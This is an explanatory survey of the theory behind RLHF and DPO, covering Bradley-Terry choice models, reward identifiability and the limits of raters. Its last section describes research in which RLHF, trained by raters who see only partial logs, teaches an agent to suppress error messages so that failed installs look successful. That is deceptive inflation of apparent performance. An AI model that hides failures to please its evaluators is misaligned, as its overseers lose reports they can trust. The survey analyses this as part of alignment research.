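# Why preference-based fine-tuning aligns language models with human intentions: the theoretical accounts

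## Preference fine-tuning and what an explanation of it must show

Preference-based fine-tuning methods change how a language model responds, using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second network to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. A later alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the judgements without the second network. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, writes that RLHF is still the dominant method, but that DPO is becoming more common and language models are increasingly used to do the judging.

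Engineers used preference fine-tuning before theorists tried to explain why it works. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of language models in general as lagging far behind the engineering. The theory of preference fine-tuning is perhaps more developed than most, because it can borrow from older statistical work on human choice. But each available account explains only part of how raters' choices produce a well-behaved model, and the accounts rest on different assumptions.

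### The training pipeline

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until it assigns high probability to the actual next token across a huge collection of documents. Llama 3, an openly released model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

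A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but the continuation may not help the person who typed it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people. A good model of text should represent that fact, but nobody wants the model to give the misconception as its answer to half of all questions on the subject.

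Developers therefore add a supervised stage, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches the general form of a helpful answer, but good demonstrations are expensive, and there is seldom one correct response when the goal is a quality such as tone or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Preference-based fine-tuning uses such comparisons as training data.

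Liu and colleagues use a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. The preference data include the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have cared about accuracy, liked the caveat, or simply favoured the fuller reply.

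In RLHF, developers collect many thousands of such records and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It should score the Ramaphosa answer above the Zuma answer and, more usefully, give sensible scores to responses that no rater has seen. The language model then generates new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. If all goes well, the model afterwards names Ramaphosa more often and also does better when asked about the president of another country. DPO starts from the same records but adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

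### Definitions and the training objective

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the model can give only the two responses above.

A *policy*, written π(y|x), is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. For example, a policy might give the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.8 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually the product of the supervised stage. In this example, it gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.4 and the Zuma answer 0.6.

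The *reward model* is a function r(x,y) meant to estimate the *true reward* r*(x,y), an unobserved score assumed to underlie people's choices. In this example, the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2 and the Zuma answer at 0.5.

The *Bradley-Terry model* connects scores to choices. It is the assumption that a rater prefers y to y' with probability

P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

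With the scores above, the gap is 1.5, and the formula predicts that raters pick the Ramaphosa answer about 82% of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict an even split. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference in points to estimate the chance of winning. The next section considers whether raters choose this way. If they do, developers can fit the reward model by finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other. For this comparison, the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.20 when the gap is 1.5.

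The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence of the policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 from the reference policy is 0.8 × log 2 + 0.2 × log(1/3), or about 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero.

RLHF runs in two stages, fitting the reward model first and then looking for the policy that maximises

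E[r(x,y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, the divergence is an average over the same prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the reference policy has an expected reward of 1.1 and the new policy 1.7. With β at 0.5 the penalty is about 0.17, and the move is well worth making. With β at 2 the penalty is 0.67, the total falls to 1.03, and the model would do better to stay where it was. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

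### Origins and the InstructGPT result

The modern method comes from work on games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem of training behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. One network fitted a reward to these choices while a second learned to maximise it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

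The same researchers also ran the method on standard benchmark tasks, which have a true reward that they hid from the learner. Between 30 minutes and five hours of comparisons were enough to learn most of these tasks. The researchers could check the result against the hidden reward, which makes this a much cleaner test than any available for language models, where an answer about South African politics, for example, has no true score to check against.

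Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and to summarise, and later to follow instructions more generally. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. They used roughly 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. To save time, contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, and each pair in a ranking counted as a comparison. The team named the resulting models InstructGPT.

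Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarisation, where answers should use only information from the prompt, but it showed no improvement on the study's tests of social bias. It could often follow instructions about computer code or in other languages, although more than 96% of the training prompts were in English.

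OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT as the default model on the company's API, reports that the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. It suggests that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This plausibly explains where the abilities came from, but not why the judgements of a few dozen contractors should bring out the abilities that people want.

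Most of the evaluators behind the 85% figure had also supplied the preferences used to train the models. To check whether this affected the result, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result does not reflect the quirks of the original raters alone. But both groups came from the same vendors and judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may misunderstand what a user meant. The experiment shows that training on raters' preferences yields outputs that raters prefer, but it gives weaker evidence that users got what they intended.

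### The explanation as a chain of claims

Most formal accounts get from the rater's click to a well-behaved policy by way of a reward function. Spelled out, the argument needs five claims:

1. A rater's choices reflect a reward, a score for each response such that the rater tends to pick the higher one.
2. That reward stands for what the person intends.
3. The rewards of different people combine into one reward worth pursuing.
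4. A finite set of comparisons is enough to recover that reward.
5. Optimising the recovered reward gives a policy that scores well on the true one.

The claim that choices reflect a reward rests partly on a classical theorem and partly on an assumption about psychology. The theorem is that an ordering of options can be represented by numbers if it obeys certain axioms, including completeness (the person can rank any two options) and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Whether annotators obey these axioms, especially when tired after hundreds of comparisons in a day, is an empirical question.

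No comparable theorem lets us infer intention from reward. If the accurate answers were also the longer ones, a hundred more comparisons like the one about South Africa would not show whether the rater values accuracy or length. The argument for this step depends on evidence about raters and on what we mean by intention.

Mathematics can show what a single reward represents when the many raters behind it disagree, but how much they disagree has to be measured. For InstructGPT, pairs of raters agreed only about 73% of the time. Neither mathematics nor measurement can settle whether the compromise is fair.

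The claim about recovering the reward from finite data is the most mathematical, but its proofs assume that choices follow a known formula and that the comparisons include the right kinds of response. The claim about optimisation is again part mathematical and part experimental. The objective above has an exact solution, which a later section derives, but experiments have to test whether training reaches it. Whether a high score on the recovered reward means a high score on the true one depends on how the two differ.

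A theorem about one of these claims is easily mistaken for a proof of the whole argument. For example, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the reward model's score for every response equals the probability that the response is acceptable, then proves that RLHF makes the more acceptable responses more likely. The result is useful because it isolates what the optimisation step contributes, and the paper acknowledges that it sets aside errors in the reward. But the proof assumes that everything before optimisation has worked. If the reward model had learned to give higher scores to responses with caveats, the same mathematics would show that RLHF produces more caveats.

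### Intention as a reward function

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defined the alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user. Ouyang and colleagues adopted this aim and extended it to implicit intentions, such as wanting an answer to be true.

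Formal work represents human intentions with a reward function. Rafailov and colleagues assume that preferences come from a latent reward r* that nobody can access. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) states the goal as outputs that align with human intentions, and takes annotated preference data to represent those intentions. The theorems are then about r*, and "doing what the person intends" means scoring well on it.

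This is a larger assumption than the notation suggests. Because r*(x,y) is a single number, it places every pair of responses on one scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that some human values may not be comparable on one scale, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of consulting a ranking they already have. The number also depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't reflect differences between people who type the same prompt. Of two people who ask the same question about the South African president, one may want only a name to settle a pub quiz, while the other is addressing a formal letter and may also want advice to check the name.

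Intentions also differ from preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what it is told from one that does what the person means, and adds that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four problems with preferences: they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive (adjusted to fit people's circumstances).

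Researchers often don't make these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined values at all. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the sample came from citations to four papers, including those on Atari games and InstructGPT, so it leans towards work in the RLHF tradition. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

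Assuming r* is reasonable because nobody can prove a guarantee about an undefined target, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that modelling people as utility maximisers has been enormously productive in economics. But *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers have shown reward maximisation to be provably useful only in formally specified decision problems or tasks with a single explicit reward function, such as games. Human preferences provide neither a formal specification nor a single explicit reward function, so the guarantees do not automatically apply to them.

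On a more modest reading, r* is whatever a particular group would favour under particular instructions, so the choice of group matters a great deal. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to review, provide evidence about some independent fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The formulas are the same in all three cases, but r* refers to something different in each. Coyne places InstructGPT's raters in the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases, and selected raters partly for agreement with their own judgements. On Coyne's reading, a proof that InstructGPT scores well on r* would show that it does what OpenAI's researchers wanted.

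## From comparisons to a reward: the model of human choice

Many functions besides the logistic function would give the better response a higher chance of winning, so anyone defending the Bradley-Terry model should explain where the logistic function comes from and what developers assume by using it.

### A rater with noisy impressions

Suppose a rater reads two responses, y and y', and picks the one that made the better impression. The impressions are r(x,y) + ε and r(x,y') + ε', where ε and ε' are independent random errors. These errors might arise because the rater skims a sentence, for example, or reads one response in a generous mood. Suppose also that each error has a standard Gumbel distribution, so it falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). This distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for the largest of many random quantities.

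Write d for the gap r(x,y) − r(x,y'). The rater picks y whenever ε' is less than ε + d. If ε equals t, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over t, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

P(y preferred to y' | x) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt.

Substituting s = e^(−t) gives the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) over s from zero to infinity. This equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

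Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the derivation from Gumbel noise followed in the 1960s. Nothing about raters implies that their errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. With equal error variance, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen under Gumbel noise and 71% under normal noise, and a gap of 2 gives 88% and 86%.

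Some derivations of Bradley-Terry don't assume noise. In 1955 I. J. Good proposed that odds should multiply, so that if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. This rule alone implies Bradley-Terry. Developers can therefore use the model without assuming Gumbel errors, but they must still assume that odds multiply, which data can contradict.

Three answers to the earlier question about the South African president illustrate the model. Answer A names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, B names only Ramaphosa, and C names Jacob Zuma. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that raters choose A over B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, B over C with the same probability, and A over C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The log-odds of these choices are 1, 1 and 2, the same as the gaps in reward.

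### What the choices identify

Someone who knows only the three probabilities in the example can take log-odds to recover the gaps between the rewards, but can recover the rewards themselves only up to an added constant. Each prompt has its own constant, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean that the model handled the first prompt better. This does little harm in training, where the policy only has to choose among responses to the prompt it has received.

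The unit of reward is also arbitrary, and this has larger consequences. Let u(x,y) be the rater's utility, or how much they value response y to prompt x, and let κ be the sharpness of their choices, which is high when the noise is small. The rater then chooses y over y' with probability σ(κ(u(x,y) − u(x,y'))), so the data determine only the product of κ and the utility gap. A careful rater who sees small differences can choose with the same probabilities as a careless rater who sees large ones. A reward gap of 1 means only that the higher-reward response is chosen 73% of the time. Since RLHF weighs reward against a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL weight β. How far training moves the policy from the reference model therefore depends partly on how carefully the raters read.

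If κ varies from pair to pair, even the ratios between gaps become ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that reward and attention cannot be separated using choices alone, however many there are. An even split between two responses might mean they are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few raters noticed.

Finally, comparisons identify the reward gap between two responses only if they link the two, directly or through a chain. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, we could add 10 to the rewards of both A and B without changing the predictions for either pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, on a connected graph of comparisons, the scores are unique once we fix the additive constant.

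Finite data need a stronger condition. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Otherwise the estimates grow without bound, as the estimated rating does for a chess player who has never lost.

Preference data for language models badly fail this condition if we treat each response as a separate item. Many prompts come with only two responses and one choice, so the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores would be infinite. A reward model avoids this because it is one network with shared parameters, so what it learns from one prompt constrains its scores on others. According to Fang and colleagues, this sharing is what allows the model to make predictions about new prompts and responses. But the links between prompts then come from how the network generalises, and no rater has checked them.

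### Why fitting works when the model is true

To see where minimising the reward model's loss leads, take one pair and suppose raters choose y over y' with true probability p. If the reward model gives the pair a gap of d, the average loss over many raters is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of the loss is σ(d) − p, which is zero only when the predicted probability equals the true one, at d = log(p/(1 − p)). The second derivative, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is always positive, so this is the only minimum. For answers A and B above, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at the correct gap of 1, and 0.86 at a gap of 3, so tripling the gap raises the loss more than ignoring the difference does.

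*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. For every pair of responses, the unrestricted minimiser of the logistic loss is the log-odds of the true preference. Under Bradley-Terry, those log-odds are differences in the true reward r*. So with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent r*, within each set of responses linked by comparisons, maximum likelihood recovers r* up to a constant for each prompt.

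A real network with a low loss could still put some pairs in the wrong order. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider two responses so alike that every network in the class must give them nearly equal scores. Scoring them equally then has almost the same loss as ranking them correctly by a small margin, even if every rater prefers the same one. They conclude that no general bound can guarantee a low rate of ranking errors from a low loss for such networks. These errors matter more when the two responses differ by one wrong digit in a dose of medicine than when they are paraphrases.

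### The triangle test

All of this assumes that a reward exists for the fit to find. There is an exact test. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds that raters choose A over B, so that ℓ(B,A) = −ℓ(A,B). Preferences follow Bradley-Terry if and only if

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0

for every three responses to the same prompt.

If the log-odds are differences in reward, the sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which is zero. In the worked example, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Conversely, if the condition holds, Wills and colleagues pick any response y₀ as a reference and define the reward of each response y as ℓ(y,y₀). Applying the condition to y, y' and y₀ then gives ℓ(y,y') = ℓ(y,y₀) − ℓ(y',y₀), which is a difference in reward. If raters have compared only some of the pairs, the sum must be zero around every closed loop of comparisons, including loops of more than three responses.

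The test is demanding because a few rewards must fit many choice probabilities. As Fang and colleagues point out, n responses have n(n−1)/2 separate choice probabilities, while Bradley-Terry has only n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that means fitting 45 probabilities with nine parameters.

The best-known case that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit is a cycle of preferences. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.7. Each log-odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the three sum to 2.54, but the model requires them to sum to zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair, so the fitted reward captures none of the raters' preferences.

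Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, again each with probability 0.7. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 7 to 3, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 0.84. The triangle sum is 0.85 instead of zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76, which preserves the order but gets all three probabilities wrong.

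A rater who knows the correct order but presses the wrong button 30% of the time would produce exactly these numbers. So people can fail the triangle test and still have a coherent ranking. Failing it shows only that no reward, combined with logistic noise, reproduces their choices.

### Whether real choices pass

To run the test directly, we need many judgements of the same pairs, and preference datasets often have only one judgement for each pair. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of the departure from Bradley-Terry to future work. (They also derive bounds on what the departure costs DPO, which belong with that method.)

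Xing found a large enough set of repeated comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a website whose visitors vote between answers from two language models. The analysis treats whole models, rather than single responses, as the items compared. It covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, after excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. Xing therefore rejected the hypothesis that any set of scores could explain the votes (p = 0.008).

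However, the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakens the result to p = 0.06. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can produce cycles even when each person is consistent, a problem that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) analyses. Bradley-Terry looks like a good approximation for ranking chatbots. It may be a worse one for ranking responses to a single prompt, where the Arena data provide little evidence.

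Language models seem to be less orderly raters, which matters when they do the judging. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They tested a weaker condition than the triangle sum: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher. Any choice model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution implies this, whether or not the noise is Gumbel.

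The language models broke the condition more than sampling noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not fix this problem, though its size in real AI-labelled preference data remains uncertain because these items are not chatbot responses.

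### Starting from the data instead of the rater

Developers fit Bradley-Terry whether or not it is true, so it's worth asking what they get. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the dataset and make no assumption about how raters choose. Let P(x,y,y') be the probability that a record in the dataset has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y'. The preference that the data encode is the share of records for a pair in which y won:

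ω(y over y' | x) = P(x,y,y') / [P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y)].

They prove that a reward reproduces these shares exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair,

P(x,y,y') / P(x,y',y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y').

The left side is the odds that y beats y', so this equation is another form of Good's multiplication rule, and the reward is log h(x,y).

One way of building a dataset guarantees this factorisation. Suppose developers draw the chosen response from a distribution p₊(y|x) and, independently, the rejected response from another distribution p₋(y|x). The odds then split into the required ratio with h = p₊/p₋, and the reward is

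r(x,y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)].

For instance, suppose the rejected response is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the chosen one is A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9%. The log ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, so the gaps between consecutive ratios are 1 and 1, as in the worked example.

On this account, the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the winners than of the losers, which is not the same as its quality. For example, if developers take all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one, the reward will favour whatever distinguishes the two models, which may include formatting habits that nobody judged.

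Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether winners and losers are independent to diagnose whether Bradley-Terry is the right model. They reasonably warn that it may not be when, for example, someone has produced the winner by editing the loser. But the diagnostic could raise many false alarms. Their theorem in the other direction shows only that, if a reward fits the data, *some* dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preferences, and this need not be the actual dataset. Suppose a model generates two responses independently and a rater chooses exactly as Bradley-Terry describes. The winner and loser are still dependent, because a poor response that wins has probably beaten another poor one. A test for independence would reject this dataset even though the reward model is correct.

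### What the fit recovers when the model is false

The most useful result in the paper is probably its decomposition of the training loss. Apart from terms that don't depend on the reward, the loss is proportional to

E[ D_KL( ω(y over y' | x) ‖ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ) ],

where each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions, and the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them. If Bradley-Terry holds, some reward brings every term to zero. If it doesn't, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, where "closest" depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

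How often each pair is compared can determine the ranking. In the earlier cycle, each answer beats the next with probability 0.7. If nobody compares C with A, the reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly, ranking A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Raters would choose A over C only 30% of the time. Comparing all three pairs equally often would have made the rewards equal.

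The fitted model can rank responses in the wrong order even when all pairs are compared equally often and the majority is right about each one. In an example from Xing, A is best, B second and C worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, perhaps because C's flaws are easy to spot next to B and hard to spot next to A. B's large margin over C raises its reward so much that the model ranks B above A, with a predicted 53% chance of winning. More votes in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the order.

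Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result in a simulation with a known reward over 16 items. They created one set of preferences that followed Bradley-Terry and another with added cycles, chosen so that the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As they increased the training data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without cycles and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 without cycles, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with them. More data brought the model closer to the best available reward, but that reward still mispredicted the choices when the preferences contained cycles.

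### Margin and connectivity

Even when a suitable reward exists, it is easier to learn from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect this. One is the *margin* of a pair, which is the size of its true reward gap. A reward model orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when margins are large.

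*Connectivity* extends the earlier requirement that comparisons link the responses. Connectivity, written λ, is the lowest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions f and g that the network could represent. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between f and g about the gaps on the training pairs, and the denominator is the variance of f − g over the responses that developers care about. If λ is near zero, two reward functions can nearly agree about the gaps on the training pairs and still disagree about the responses that matter. In the simple case where each response has its own separate score, λ is zero exactly when the comparison graph splits into unlinked pieces.

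The two properties combine in a bound. With high probability, and for any threshold k > 0, the share of pairs that the fitted reward orders correctly is at least

Pr(margin ≥ k) − D · Comp / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and Comp grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. (The rate at which it shrinks is a matter for the section on sample complexity.) Raising k reduces the second term but also leaves fewer pairs with a large enough margin.

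The simulations support both parts of the bound. When the researchers kept the order of the responses but spaced their rewards evenly, so that no gap was very small, the network learned the order from far fewer comparisons. The advantage shrank with more data. They then kept the reward fixed and varied which responses appeared as losers. Choosing almost exclusively very bad or very good losers gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not always give good accuracy. Choosing losers to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

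They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using fixed internal representations from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
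| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, have larger margins than SHP but do worse, plausibly because they have low connectivity to the test set. But four datasets are too few to establish much, and connectivity doesn't fully predict their ranking, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity and slightly beats HH-RLHF. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, not from people. Developers can at least compute connectivity before they train on a dataset. The true margin depends on the reward they are trying to learn, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to measure or increase it directly.

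## When a rater's choices do not reflect the rater's intentions

Suppose a rater who wants accurate answers mistakenly believes that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president. Of the two answers in the earlier example, this rater picks "Jacob Zuma". The reward that best fits this choice scores the Zuma answer higher, but the reward that matches what the rater wants scores the Ramaphosa answer higher. The basic theory uses one symbol, r*, for both. If the two rewards differ, more comparisons from the same rater only give a more precise estimate of the reward that fits the rater's choices, and the Bradley-Terry model may still fit those comparisons perfectly.

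### Judging by what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model did. This often happens when a language model works as an agent, running commands or reading web pages while the rater sees only a log or a summary.

Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its *return*, meaning the total true reward along the way. The rater sees only an observation O(s) and forms a belief B(s' | O(s)) about which sequence s' lies behind it. The apparent return is the average under that belief:

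G_obs(s) = Σ_s' B(s' | O(s)) G(s').

The rater then chooses one sequence over another with probability σ(κ × the difference in apparent return). These choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so they would pass the triangle test. But standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited data, it recovers G_obs up to a constant and then trains the policy to make outcomes look as good as possible.

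In the paper's first example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics cards) normally, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The penalty for hiding a failure is adjustable and is set to 5 here. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it stopped.

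| Outcome | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −1 |
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers only | −9 | −1 |

If the installation works 80% of the time, trying it normally has an expected return of 8, and trying it with errors suppressed has an expected return of 7. But the second option's return appears to be 8.6, so RLHF selects it. In general, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + c), where c is the penalty for hiding a failure. In this example, the threshold is 50%.

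A more suspicious rater would fix this case but create a problem in another. Suppose the rater's suspicion is 60% and the installation works only 20% of the time. The agent should now stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But stopping produces the same log as a hidden failure, so the rater estimates its return as −5. Trying the installation normally has a return of −1, which the rater estimates correctly, so RLHF trains the agent to try the installation when it should stop.

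In the second example, revealing information lowers the agent's expected return. The agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. A "verbose" option also reports success, but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. Suppose stopping is worth 1, a quiet success 6, a verbose success 5 and a failure 0, and that installation again works 80% of the time. The quiet installation is best, with an expected return of 4.8, compared with 4 for the verbose one.

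RLHF never selects the quiet installation, however much the rater trusts the agent, because a successful quiet installation looks exactly like stopping, and stopping carries no risk of a visible failure. The agent learns either to stop or to produce the long log, depending on whether the rater thinks a silent log means success with more or less than 60% probability. At 90%, stopping appears to be worth 5.5, so the agent learns not to install NumPy at all. At 30%, stopping appears to be worth only 2.5, so the agent learns to produce the long log.

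Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, RLHF can select a suboptimal policy in only two ways. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better, this difference must be larger for the selected policy. The selected policy must therefore have either a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and neither requires the model to intend anything.

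Their experiments simulate these two small examples, so they mostly confirm the algebra. But they cite other studies in which RLHF with poorly informed or hurried evaluators produced misleading behaviour. The theorem can't establish how often this happens in ordinary training.

### When the true reward is still recoverable

One reply is to build the rater's beliefs into the reward model. If developers know B, they can look for a true return G that explains the choices, instead of treating the apparent return as the true one. Lang and colleagues show that the choices determine the return, up to a constant, if and only if no nonzero change to the return meets two conditions: some assignment of rewards to states could produce it, and it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. No choice can reveal a change that meets both.

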